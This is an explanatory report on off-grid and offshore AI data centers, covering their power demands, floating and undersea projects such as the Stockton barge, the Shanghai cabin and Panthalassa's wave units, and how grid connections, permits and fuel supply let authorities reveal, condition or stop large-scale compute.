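# Off-grid power for offshore and remote data centers, and the oversight it removes or keeps

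## What does it mean for a data center to leave the grid, and what counts as oversight?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most draw their electricity from the public grid, the shared network of power plants and lines. An off-grid (or islanded) data center generates all its own power and has no electrical connection to the grid, not even for backup. Off-grid data centers were rare until about 2025. Since then, developers of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have announced dozens of campuses that would generate their own power, mostly by burning natural gas, and a few companies hope to put data centers at sea.

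A grid connection lets outsiders oversee a data center. The utility has to know where a big customer is and how much power it will draw, regulators can attach terms to the connection, and someone other than the owner can cut the power. A data center that never connects avoids all three. It may still need an air permit for its turbines, a flag registration if it is on a vessel, or a licence and fuel for its reactor, but it is much less clear how well these requirements replace the oversight that comes with a grid connection.

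### Why AI needs so much steady power

Training an AI model means adjusting it, over and over, against a vast body of data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a frontier model (one of the most capable) at around 10^26 calculations. Companies get through that many by running hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs, at the same time. The chips exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall with 72 GPUs inside, draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center draws, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permit records.)

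The chips cost far more than the electricity that runs them, so owners are reluctant to leave them idle. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) models national demand by assuming that training servers work at 80% of their maximum on average. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, it assumes only 20% in 2030.

Data center demand stays high month after month, but it can fluctuate sharply from one second to the next. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported swings of hundreds of megawatts within seconds. A regional grid is big enough to absorb these swings, but at an isolated power plant they can trip the equipment.

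A grid also provides reliability. Data center operators want power 99.999% of the time, the "five nines", which allows about five minutes of outage a year. *Off-Grid Data Centers*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, cites an investor who puts the figure for a single coal or gas plant near 90%, which would mean more than five weeks of outage a year. An off-grid developer has to make up the difference with spare generators and batteries.

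### Megawatts in homes and in chips

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Both measure the rate at which something uses or produces energy. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). That is an average draw of about 1.23 kilowatts over the 8,760 hours in a year. One megawatt is therefore enough for about 810 homes, and one gigawatt for about 810,000.

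The best yardstick for estimating how many chips a given amount of power can run is a single building at the Texas campus described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The building has 103 MW of power for its computers and holds an estimated 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is a little under 500 chips per megawatt, or about half a million per gigawatt.

Those 103 MW are the building's IT load, the power that the computers themselves draw. Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the two:

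PUE = total facility power ÷ IT load

Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power by taking the power its GPUs draw and multiplying by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and losses. The product is 2.44, so the GPUs account for only about 41% of the site's peak consumption. The 1.4 is a PUE at full load. Most published PUEs are annual averages, but a private power plant should be sized for the peak. Much of the confusion about how big these sites are also comes from mixing up IT load and total power. For example, Epoch AI (2026) gives the Abilene campus 824 MW of IT load and a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, and both figures are reasonable.

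A generator's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. The same investor put this at 20% to 35% at best for wind and solar, in a discussion mostly about Texas. At 25%, a campus with 1 GW of IT load and a PUE of 1.4 would need 5.6 GW of solar panels or wind turbines to match its consumption over a year, plus storage for the hours when they produce too little.

As of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of IT load. That is more than the city of San Diego's average load of about 800 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but the trend is clearly upward, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Nationally, Smith and colleagues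 estimate that data centers of all kinds used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and forecast 11.8% for 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

### Why developers stop waiting for the grid

To connect to the grid, a large customer must go through interconnection, in which the utility studies how the new demand would affect the network, the parties sign a contract, and somebody builds the substations and lines. In northern Virginia this now takes as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey of US data centers that plan their own generation. In Texas the queue of large customers grew from 63 GW to about 226 GW in under a year. One Ohio utility stopped signing data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. Meanwhile, the biggest AI campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

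Waiting for a grid connection is expensive. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that price, a gigawatt that sits unconnected for three years forgoes about $35 billion, and even an inefficient gas engine looks cheap by comparison. Elon Musk's company xAI took this route in 2024, when it trucked mobile gas generators to its Colossus site in Memphis and had the first chips running in about four months.

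Thomas found 59 US projects with about 90 GW of planned generation. Only about 2 GW of it was running by mid-2026, mostly at xAI's sites, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found a similar gap worldwide, with 2 GW of on-site gas power operating and about 114 GW planned. Thomas expects the US total to reach 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction, which even at the high end is a small part of what developers have planned.

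### Connected, half-connected and islanded

A grid-connected data center normally gets its power from the utility and keeps diesel generators for outages. Skybox Datacenters, which develops campuses of up to 600 MW in Texas, has preferred this arrangement and has turned to on-site power for newer projects only because the wait for a grid connection is so long.

Behind-the-meter power means generation on the customer's side of the utility's meter, usually with a grid connection kept alongside it. Stargate Abilene, the standard example, has 360 MW of gas turbines on site and two grid substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW. Outsiders can mistake such a site for an off-grid one. In January 2026, Latitude Media described the Texas Stargate project as a gas microgrid with no public plans for a grid connection, although the smaller substation had been there since 2022.

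A fully islanded site has no grid connection. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a facility entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, after the local utility told the company that a connection was many years away. Vantage still plans to connect eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Meta has a similar plan for its El Paso data center, where 813 small gas generators will supply power off-grid for five years and may then join the utility's system. If both sites connect, whatever control comes with the grid will only have been delayed.

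Other developers may intend to stay off the grid long term. The largest proposals of 2025 were for AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and operate their own off-grid supply, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Still, Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, who campaigns for laws that would make private grids easier to build, expects the vast majority of US data centers to stay connected. Announcements also tend to use "behind-the-meter" and "off-grid" interchangeably. Thomas's 59 projects include both kinds, so not all of his 90 GW is off-grid.

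### On land and at sea

Nearly all off-grid data center development is happening on remote land. A campus there may be hours from a city, but it cannot move, its fuel usually arrives by pipeline, and it is subject to the law of one country and usually one state or province.

An offshore data center's physical form affects how easily it can be moved and where it can get power. A moored barge is a floating hull tied to a quay or anchored to the seabed. Its owner can tow it elsewhere, and in a harbor it can take power from shore by cable, so a floating data center may still be on the grid. A fixed platform stands on the seabed like an oil rig and is about as hard to move. A drifting unit has no permanent attachment, so it has to generate its power on board and send its data by radio or satellite.

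Which country's law applies depends partly on distance from the coast. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, a coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) out. From there to 200 nautical miles (370 km), it may claim an exclusive economic zone, or EEZ, where it has rights over such things as fish, seabed minerals and energy from wind and water, but not full sovereignty. Beyond the EEZs lie the high seas, which belong to no state. A ship there is under the law of its flag state, the country where its owner registered it.

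### Why anyone wants to oversee large compute

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for overseeing it. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can count them and keep them from particular buyers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send anywhere. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and a big cluster of them uses so much power that it is hard to hide.

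Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to regulate training rather than wait and regulate what people do with the finished model. First, a single copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so once thieves or the developer have spread copies, nobody can find them all. Second, some harms do not depend on wide use. A design for a dangerous pathogen can travel far from the one computer that produced it, and a model can do damage inside the company that built it before any release. Frontier training happens earlier than use and in far fewer places.

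The same paper describes weaknesses in this approach. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, some dangerous models may be small and specialized, and close monitoring of computing threatens privacy and concentrates power in whoever does the monitoring. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

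### Reveal, condition, stop

A regulatory hook is anything, legal or physical, that lets a public authority discover a facility, impose conditions on it, or stop it. Many hooks allow only one of these.

Revealing a site means letting the authorities learn that it exists, where it is and roughly how large it is. Air permits do this surprisingly well. Thomas found that they often list exact turbine models and capacities, which developers' press releases leave out. It is harder to learn what happens inside. Epoch AI can estimate a site's chips from its cooling equipment but often cannot say for sure who is using them.

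Conditions are the terms on which a facility may operate, such as a cap on emissions or a duty to report. Their force depends on what the authority can do if the operator ignores them.

An authority can stop a data center in two ways. It can refuse permission before the site starts up, as New Mexico did when it blocked a gas pipeline meant to feed the 2.45 GW power plant of another Stargate campus, which will now probably miss its 2027 opening. It can also shut down a site that is already running. A 2025 Texas law, for example, lets the grid operator do this to loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress. Only a shutdown would help against a training run already under way, and it would not recall a model that someone had copied elsewhere.

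Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute similarly, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation is the loosest match, because they use it to mean steering computing power toward some projects and away from others, and few permit conditions go that far.

Nearly all regulation of a data center's power exists for reasons unrelated to AI, so the control it gives over AI is indirect. For example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued an alert that lists AI training alongside cryptocurrency mining as a "computational load" (NERC, 2026). NERC is worried about the extreme power fluctuations that training causes, and it plans binding standards that could take effect in 2027, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* (2026). A company could satisfy a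 rule about fluctuations by smoothing its demand with batteries, whatever it was training. Similarly, an agency can refuse an air permit over nitrogen dioxide, but it would probably be on weak legal ground if it refused because it distrusted the model.

A rule designed to oversee AI would look more like the bill described in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt data center projects until national safeguards ensure, among other things, that AI is safe. The House version, described in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would prohibit both new construction and the expansion of existing sites, regardless of where they get their electricity. Neither chamber is likely to advance the proposal, according to WRTV's *Sanders,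 Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

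## Which floating and offshore data centers exist or are being built?

No large floating data center was operating anywhere at the end of November 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026) quotes. Two small data centers were running, one on a barge in California and the other in a cabin under the sea off Shanghai. Together they have about 9 MW, less than 1% of the IT load at New Carlisle, and both are connected to the grid. A much smaller unit that makes its own electricity from waves was about to go to sea in early December. Almost everything else is still a design, though some of the designs come from large shipbuilders.

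### The Stockton barge and the Shanghai cabin

Nautilus Data Technologies opened its data center in the Port of Stockton, California, in April 2021. It sits on a converted freight barge on the San Joaquin River, and an 18-mile fiber ring links it to the local telecom hub (Persall, 2021, *Nautilus commissions water-cooled data center at Port of Stockton*). It gets its power from the regional utility, PG&E. Tenants mostly use it for backup and disaster recovery, and one is an AI company, according to *For Stockton Data Barge, It's All About Colocation, Colocation, Colocation* (Industry Insider — California).

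The barge has about 6.5 MW of IT load, and Nautilus had leased 86% of it when it put the whole complex up for sale at $45 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale at $45m*. The technology works and found customers, but Nautilus has not built another barge. The company now concentrates on selling cooling equipment, and the other barges it had planned would need a partner to take them over.

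The Shanghai facility stands about 10 km offshore, beside a wind farm in the Lingang district. A steel frame on piles in the seabed supports the electrical equipment on a platform above the water and the servers in a submerged cylindrical cabin. The facility began running in February 2026, according to *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026), although official accounts date its formal opening to May. Only the first phase, of 2.3 MW, is running. The 24 MW often given in news stories is the planned total for both phases.

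The undersea data center is also less independent of the grid than official descriptions suggest. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) describes power that flows straight from the turbines to the servers and bypasses the usual grid routes. But Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) lists three sources of supply: the wind farm, the onshore grid and backup diesel generators. A cable does run to the turbines, but the grid company provides backup power and also sells the operator, HiCloud, its wind power. HiCloud pays about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour, more than double what the wind farm's supply would cost directly.

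### Panthalassa's drifting wave units

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, builds the clearest example of an off-grid data center at sea. Its current model, Ocean-3, is a steel vessel 170 feet (52 m) long and 25 feet (8 m) wide that floats mostly underwater. As the waves move it, seawater rises through a long tube into a reservoir, then runs out through a turbine that drives a generator. The electricity powers GPUs on board. It has no anchor, cable or engine. The waves push it along, and a shape cut into the bottom of the hull works as an underwater sail, which should let it stay within a set area of ocean.

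Ocean-3 had not yet launched but had reached its last stop before heading out to sea, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of December 3 that The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* summarizes. It will generate about 30 kilowatts, less than a third of what one standard Nvidia rack draws and enough for about 15 chips at the Abilene building's ratio of chips to power. Ocean-4, the first commercial model, should generate about 200 kilowatts and is due in 2027.

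Panthalassa raised $140 million in the spring from a group that included the investor Peter Thiel, and another $250 million in December at a valuation of nearly $2 billion (Turoczy, 2026, *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*). In November it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where it wants to build its floating data centers on an assembly line instead of one at a time (OPB, 2026, *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers*). Investors are betting that it can make them in very large numbers. Prototypes in 2021 and 2024 tested power generation, onboard computing and navigation, but nobody has yet shown that a fleet can earn money.

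### Barges in rivers and harbors

The most advanced large project is a pair of 50 MW units for a river in Texas. The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries would build them, and Mousterian, a Dallas developer, would operate them. The 50 MW is IT load, according to Mousterian's announcement in Pipeline's *M3, Samsung to Partner on First US Floating Data Center* (2026). Samsung is aiming for 2028, but the companies' contract, signed on July 22, 2026, covers only design and engineering. A construction contract depends on Mousterian finding a tenant, and it had not signed one by the start of December. Samsung has met OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google to learn what they need, but as Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) notes, this does not make any of them the tenant.

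The Texas units would not be off-grid, since Samsung says they will sit close to the riverbank and connect to the local grid. Mousterian wants to moor its barges beside existing power plants with spare electricity, and it is developing a site next to a gas plant in Houston. Depending on the wiring, the barges could use ordinary grid supply or behind-the-meter power. The companies have not named the river, which a campaigner at the advocacy group Public Citizen called "telling" in *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026). They will have to tell at least the utility before it can connect the units.

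Speed is the main selling point. Samsung claims it can deliver a unit in as little as 12 months, about a year sooner than a comparable project on land. Elliott Bay Design Group, the naval architect of the Stockton barge, estimates two to three years in MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* (2026), compared with five to eight for a large facility on land. But Epoch AI found that the biggest AI campuses on land take under two years, so the advantage may be small or absent. A barge that uses the grid also still has to wait for its connection.

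Many barges would take power from shore because, according to Elliott Bay, the generators, fuel, exhaust systems and spares needed to generate it on board can take up more space than the data center itself. One solution is to put the power plant on a second vessel. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, a Japanese shipping company, wants to build or convert a ship that would stay moored in port and draw power from either the shore or a separate power vessel. Its partner Karpowership, a Turkish company, already builds floating power plants and has a unit that plans floating data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Power-Barge Firm Plans Floating Data Centers to Meet AI Demand* (2025).

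The American startup Atomarine has so far only designed a similar arrangement farther offshore. Its website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, describes moored platforms of 75 to 100 MW with a gas-burning power vessel alongside and a data link to shore. Reactors would later replace the gas.

Other designs put computing and power generation on one hull. Seatrium, a Singapore shipyard group, has designed a 30 MW barge that would tie up at a jetty and carry six 5 MW computing modules and its own power generation. Samsung's 50 MW unit has a self-powered version that could run on fuel cells supplied with liquefied natural gas, according to James (2026), in *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*.

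### What an approval in principle certifies

Seatrium and Samsung both advertise an "approval in principle" for their designs. These approvals come from classification societies, private organizations that write technical rules for ships and offshore structures, review designs against those rules and inspect what is built. Insurers and lenders rely on the societies' certificates. An approval in principle is the earliest and weakest certificate, and means that the society has looked at a concept and found no obvious reason why a finished design could not meet its rules.

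Samsung's 50 MW design still faced further review after its approval in principle. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gave that approval in May 2026, after what ABS (2026) describes as design reviews based on class requirements. In August, ABS (2026) announced an agreement to review the same design against its own applicable rules and those of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. On the same day, it gave approval in principle to a 200 MW version.

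An approval in principle is not permission to build or operate. It does not cover a particular site, warm water discharge, generator exhaust or a grid connection, and it does not show that the project has a customer. The TechSpot headline *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships, and it's already got regulatory approval* (2026) therefore overstates what Samsung has.

In the United States, full classification can be optional. The Coast Guard does not inspect a floating data center that is tethered to shore and carries no passengers, according to MarineLink, so most owners volunteer for classification and hire the body that checks the hull.

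### Wind and wave designs

Aikido Technologies, an American company, has designed a floating wind platform with built-in data halls and batteries. It proposes farms with IT loads from 30 MW to more than 1 GW. It is developing a proof-of-concept unit in Norway and plans its first commercial project in the UK for 2028. The wind and batteries would power the computers for most of the year, but Wind Systems' *Aikido launches floating data center* reports that Aikido intends to keep a grid connection, mainly for the summer months.

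Exascale Labs and EnergyBank plan an off-grid 800 kW data center pilot powered by a 2.3 MW floating turbine that has stood off Norway since 2009 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Exascale Labs Partners With EnergyBank On Floating Wind Data Center Pilot In Norway*). The computers would need about 35% of the turbine's maximum output around the clock, so batteries would have to supply them during calm spells. The agreement is non-binding, and EnergyBank still has to raise the money.

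Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, proposes moored units called Blue Core that would each produce 500 kilowatts to 1 MW from waves and sunlight, with batteries for calm, overcast periods. In a 13-month trial that ended in 2024, the wave machine behind the design survived storms and kept generating in waves as high as 40 feet (12 m). But it made only about 10 kilowatts, and less in smaller seas, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). Each Blue Core unit would have to produce at least 50 times as much. Mocean expects early commercial units from 2030. Ocean Power Technologies, which makes wave-powered buoys, has signed only a non-binding letter of intent with the AI company Stratum, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPT, Stratum Join Forces on Renewable-Powered Offshore Data Centers* (2026).

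### Which ones are really off-grid

| Project | Stage, early December 2026 | Size | Power | Position and data link | Off-grid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | Operating since 2021 | 6.5 MW | Grid | Moored in port; fiber | No |
| Lingang, Shanghai | First phase operating | 2.3 MW (24 MW planned) | Wind, grid, diesel | Fixed to the seabed; subsea fiber | No |
| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | Built, awaiting launch | 30 kW | Waves | Drifting; satellite | Yes |
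| Samsung and Mousterian | Design contract | 2 × 50 MW | Grid | Moored by a riverbank; cable | No |
| Mitsui and Karpowership | Plan | Not fixed | Shore or power vessel | Moored in port | Depends on the port |
| Seatrium | Approval in principle | 30 MW | On board | Moored at a jetty | Possibly |
| Aikido | Prototype in development | 30 MW to 1 GW or more | Wind, batteries, grid | Floating platform | No |
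| Exascale and EnergyBank | Non-binding agreement | 800 kW | Wind, batteries | Beside a floating turbine | Yes |
| Mocean Blue Core | Design | 0.5 to 1 MW | Waves, sun, batteries | Moored; satellite | Yes |
| Atomarine | Design | 75 to 100 MW per platform | Gas vessel, later reactors | Moored; link to shore | Yes |

The larger projects here would depend more on outside suppliers for power. The units that would need neither a grid nor fuel deliveries produce at most 1 MW each. Atomarine's platforms would be far larger but would need continuing gas deliveries, so a supplier or a port authority could still stop them from operating. The largest project with a signed engineering contract, a floating data center in Texas, would be an ordinary grid customer.

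### Cooling, corrosion and repair

Cold water is the main engineering reason to put computers at sea. A closed loop of liquid carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger, where river water or seawater absorbs it through a metal wall. The Shanghai cabin uses copper pipes for this, and its designers put its PUE at no more than 1.15. Its developers claim the design cuts electricity use by 22.8%. Cho Jin-kyun, a professor at Hanbat National University in South Korea, estimates a saving of about 10% for floating data centers. The estimates probably differ mostly because they assume land-based data centers of different efficiency.

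River water leaves the Stockton cooling equipment about 4°F (2°C) warmer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center*. Elliott Bay says the effect on the river is negligible a short distance from the hull, but that assessment covers only 6.5 MW. The Texas pair would release about 15 times as much heat and would need about 11 cubic metres of water every second to keep to the same 4°F rise. Cho warns that warm discharge could cause environmental problems at such sites.

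Salt water corrodes metal, salty air gets into electronics, and barnacles and mussels clog intakes and coat heat exchangers, making them less effective. Filters must also keep out debris without trapping fish, so the Stockton barge draws water in slowly through special screens. Outside sheltered water, constant motion also strains servers, pipes and generators. Samsung is designing for rivers and areas behind breakwaters, and the server maker Supermicro is testing whether its machines can survive at sea.

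Repairs become harder with distance. The Shanghai designers kept the power equipment above the waterline because maintenance had been a major problem in a 2020 pilot. Aikido's platforms could house technicians for days at a time. Mocean would pull a whole unit out of its group to repair it or replace the GPUs. If a part fails on a Panthalassa unit hundreds of miles from land, a repair that would take a technician ashore minutes may require a voyage, or the computers may sit idle until the unit next comes in.

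### What a satellite link can carry

TechSpot cites Bryson Robertson of the University of Victoria as saying that a subsea cable can carry the data but can also use up a young project's budget before the technology is proven. Panthalassa and Mocean therefore plan to use satellites, and both mainly intend to run inference. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026) quotes a press release in which Panthalassa describes sending only the finished output ashore, as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

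Text needs little bandwidth. A token is about four characters, so a million tokens per second would need only about 32 megabits per second, roughly what a home broadband connection carries. Such a unit would suit chat, coding help and document processing, but would be much less suited to video or the bulk backups that fill the Stockton barge.

A satellite link of 200 megabits per second is probably too slow for training a frontier model across several units. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one copy would take about 22 hours to send. That is tolerable for delivering a new model every few months, and the owner could also load it in port. But machines that train a model together normally exchange updates about as large as the model after every step, and a large run has many thousands of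 steps. Compressing the updates or sending them less often helps, but probably not enough. A single unit could still train or adapt a small model with the chips it has on board.

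## Could offshore power without a grid reach the gigawatt scale of frontier AI training?

On paper, offshore power without a grid could reach a gigawatt in several ways. Burning shipped gas is the only one that needs no new kind of power plant, and a gigawatt of computing would burn a large tanker's load about every three weeks. Wind would need backup for calm weather, wave power would need thousands of machines that nobody has yet proven at full size, and reactor barges would be much easier to run at a pier than on the open sea. A gigawatt may also soon be too little for frontier training.

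### How much power frontier training needs

New Carlisle, the largest campus today, has just over 1 GW of IT load, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 MW. Epoch AI expects five sites to pass 1.5 GW by 2028, led by Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin at about 2,263 MW.

A campus can divide its chips among many jobs, so a single training run may use much less power than the whole campus. The largest runs drew about 100 to 150 MW in 2025, according to S&P Global, citing a joint study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute of the electric power industry. The study forecasts that the largest runs will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The forecast starts from the compute used in a frontier run, which grows four to five times a year, then allows for more efficient chips and longer runs, both of which reduce the power needed at any one moment. The study did not model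 in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity, so the upper end is especially uncertain.

### A gigawatt from wind, sun and waves

An offshore data center with 1 GW of IT load, a PUE of 1.1 and no grid connection would need 1.1 GW of power. At full power all year, it would use 26.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or about 9,600 GWh a year. The PUE is the middle of the range that *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) gives for floating platforms cooled by seawater. Real training averages somewhat less than full power, but the power plant still has to cover the peaks.

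Chin and colleagues put the capacity factor of offshore wind at 40% to 55%. At 50%, the site needs 2.2 GW of wind capacity, or 147 turbines of 15 MW each. If the turbines stand 1.7 km apart, about seven rotor diameters, they occupy roughly 425 square kilometres, equal to a square more than 20 km on a side.

That is a large wind farm but not an unreasonable one. However, it produces enough energy only on average. If the wind drops for five days and the turbines produce 10% of their maximum, the site is short of 0.88 GW for 120 hours, or about 106 GWh. Covering that shortfall would take about 21,000 standard battery containers, each holding about 5 MWh. Seasonal shortfalls are harder to cover, because no affordable battery can store winter wind energy until summer. If the summer capacity factor is 40%, the developer needs 2.75 GW of turbines, or 183 machines, to meet average demand in those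 months.

Solar power has a similar problem every night. At an assumed capacity factor of 20%, the site needs 5.5 GW of panels, which would cover about 93 square kilometres at the density of a solar farm on land (4.17 acres per megawatt). It would need about 15 GWh of storage to get through a 14-hour night, and about 92 GWh to get through five days at 30% of normal output. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) found in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that the worst five-day stretch matters far more than average sunshine. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but continuous solar power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California one. A developer choosing an offshore site would therefore need to know its worst week as well as its annual average.

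Wave power would need even more equipment. Chin and colleagues give it a capacity factor of 20% to 35%, so at 30% the generators would need a total capacity of about 3.7 GW. The example would need 2,000 of Mocean's units, at 500 kilowatts of computing each. It would need 5,500 of Panthalassa's planned Ocean-4 units if the company's figure of 200 kilowatts each is an average, and more if it is a peak. If the units were spaced 500 metres apart, the two fleets would cover about 500 and 1,400 square kilometres.

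TechSpot reports that Mocean's chief executive is aiming for 1 GW within five years and 10 GW within ten, in clusters of up to 100 MW. Since the company expects its first commercial units in 2030, it would have to build most of the 2,000 units needed for the first gigawatt in a year or two.

### What fills the gap in Aikido's design

Aikido's floating platform is the most specific published attempt to run AI computers mostly on offshore wind. Each platform has a 15 to 18 MW turbine, batteries, and 10 to 12 MW of computing, with a PUE below 1.08, according to w.media's *Aikido unveils AO60DC floating offshore AI compute and wind platform* (2026).

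At a capacity factor of 50%, the turbine averages 7.5 to 9 MW. Computers and cooling at full load use about 10.8 to 13 MW, so the turbine supplies only around 70% of the energy they need. Even the largest turbine with the smallest computing load would need a capacity factor of 60%, above the top of Chin and colleagues' range. Batteries cannot close this gap because they only shift the turbine's output from windy hours to calm ones.

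Aikido plans to keep a grid connection to supply the missing power. The batteries can charge before the grid comes under stress, according to Wind Systems. The turbine and batteries may still cover most operating hours, as Aikido states, if the computers often run below full load. At 70% of full load, 10 MW of computing would use about as much energy in a year as a 15 MW turbine generates. But a customer who has paid for the chips will probably want to use them more than that, and even at 70% the wind would fall short in summer.

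Reaching a gigawatt would take 83 to 100 of these platforms. At full load they would draw more than 300 MW from shore on average, and nearly all of their 1.08 GW during a long calm. The cable would have to be big enough to carry that peak unless the owner agreed to shut computers down. Chin and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about offshore computing, also recommend batteries, a backup cable to shore and at least two sources of generation.

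A small amount of gas could replace the cable. For sites on land, *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes 90% solar and 10% gas, because the gas covers the rare long lulls that would otherwise require huge batteries. An offshore wind farm could use gas the same way. It would need about 1.1 GW of generators that sat idle most of the time, but they would burn only a tenth of the fuel needed to run on gas alone.

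### A tanker every three weeks

The fuel for an all-gas site would come as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled until it becomes a liquid. Assume that a large carrier delivers 174,000 cubic metres, that each cubic metre holds 6.2 megawatt-hours of heat, and that an efficient plant turns half of the heat into electricity. One cargo then lasts:

174,000 × 6.2 × 0.5 ÷ 26,400 megawatt-hours a day ≈ 20 days

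That makes about 18 cargoes a year. With simpler turbines that convert only 36% of the heat to electricity, a cargo would last about 15 days. The site would also need a floating tank that holds at least one cargo, so a late ship would not stop the computers.

The generators themselves would take up little room. Fourteen 100 MW power vessels would be enough to give the site a quarter more capacity than it needs, to allow for breakdowns. If each kept 500 metres clear on every side, together they would occupy about 11 square kilometres.

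The supply line is much harder to conceal or do without. Each delivery requires an export terminal, a seller and a specialized ship nearly 300 metres long, and deliveries must continue for as long as the computers run. A government that could persuade the seller or the shipowner to stop could shut the site within weeks without going near it. A 4 GW training run, the low end of the 2030 forecast, would need a cargo every five or six days, and a 16 GW run would need one every day and a half. A wind-powered site that got only 10% of its energy from gas would need about two cargoes a year, so outsiders would have far less to see and far less leverage.

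### Sixteen reactor barges

*Floating Nuclear Power Data Center*, published by the ship classification society ABS, describes a concept for a barge with four small reactors that produce 70 MW of electricity for the servers and their cooling. The example would need 16 such barges with 64 reactors, or 18 barges if each produced power 90% of the time. The barges would arrive fueled, so they would not need regular fuel deliveries by tanker.

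ABS designed the barge for a pier in sheltered water. It warns that an offshore site would be "significantly challenging", because a satellite link adds delay, a subsea data cable is expensive, the crew would have to live aboard and backup power would be hard to arrange. It suggests considering offshore sites for a version of about 200 MW, which would need more cooling water, but only with an underwater fiber cable and permanent quarters. A fleet of these barges could reach a gigawatt without a grid connection, but it would most likely be moored in a harbor.

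Reactors also adjust too slowly for the sudden power swings of AI training. ABS puts the limit for modern small designs at about 10% of rated power per minute. If the whole load disappeared at once, batteries would have to absorb about 0.1 GWh while the reactors reduced their output, less than a thousandth of the storage the wind farm needs for the five-day calm. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated an islanded 300 MW AI site and found that solar panels and batteries with suitable controls could hold its voltage and frequency steady.

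| Source | Installed capacity | Units | Sea area for power | Storage | Fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2.2 GW, or 2.75 GW for summer | 147 to 183 turbines | 425 to 530 km² | 106 GWh for a five-day calm | None |
| Solar | 5.5 GW | Panels | 93 km² | 15 GWh a night, 92 GWh for five dull days | None |
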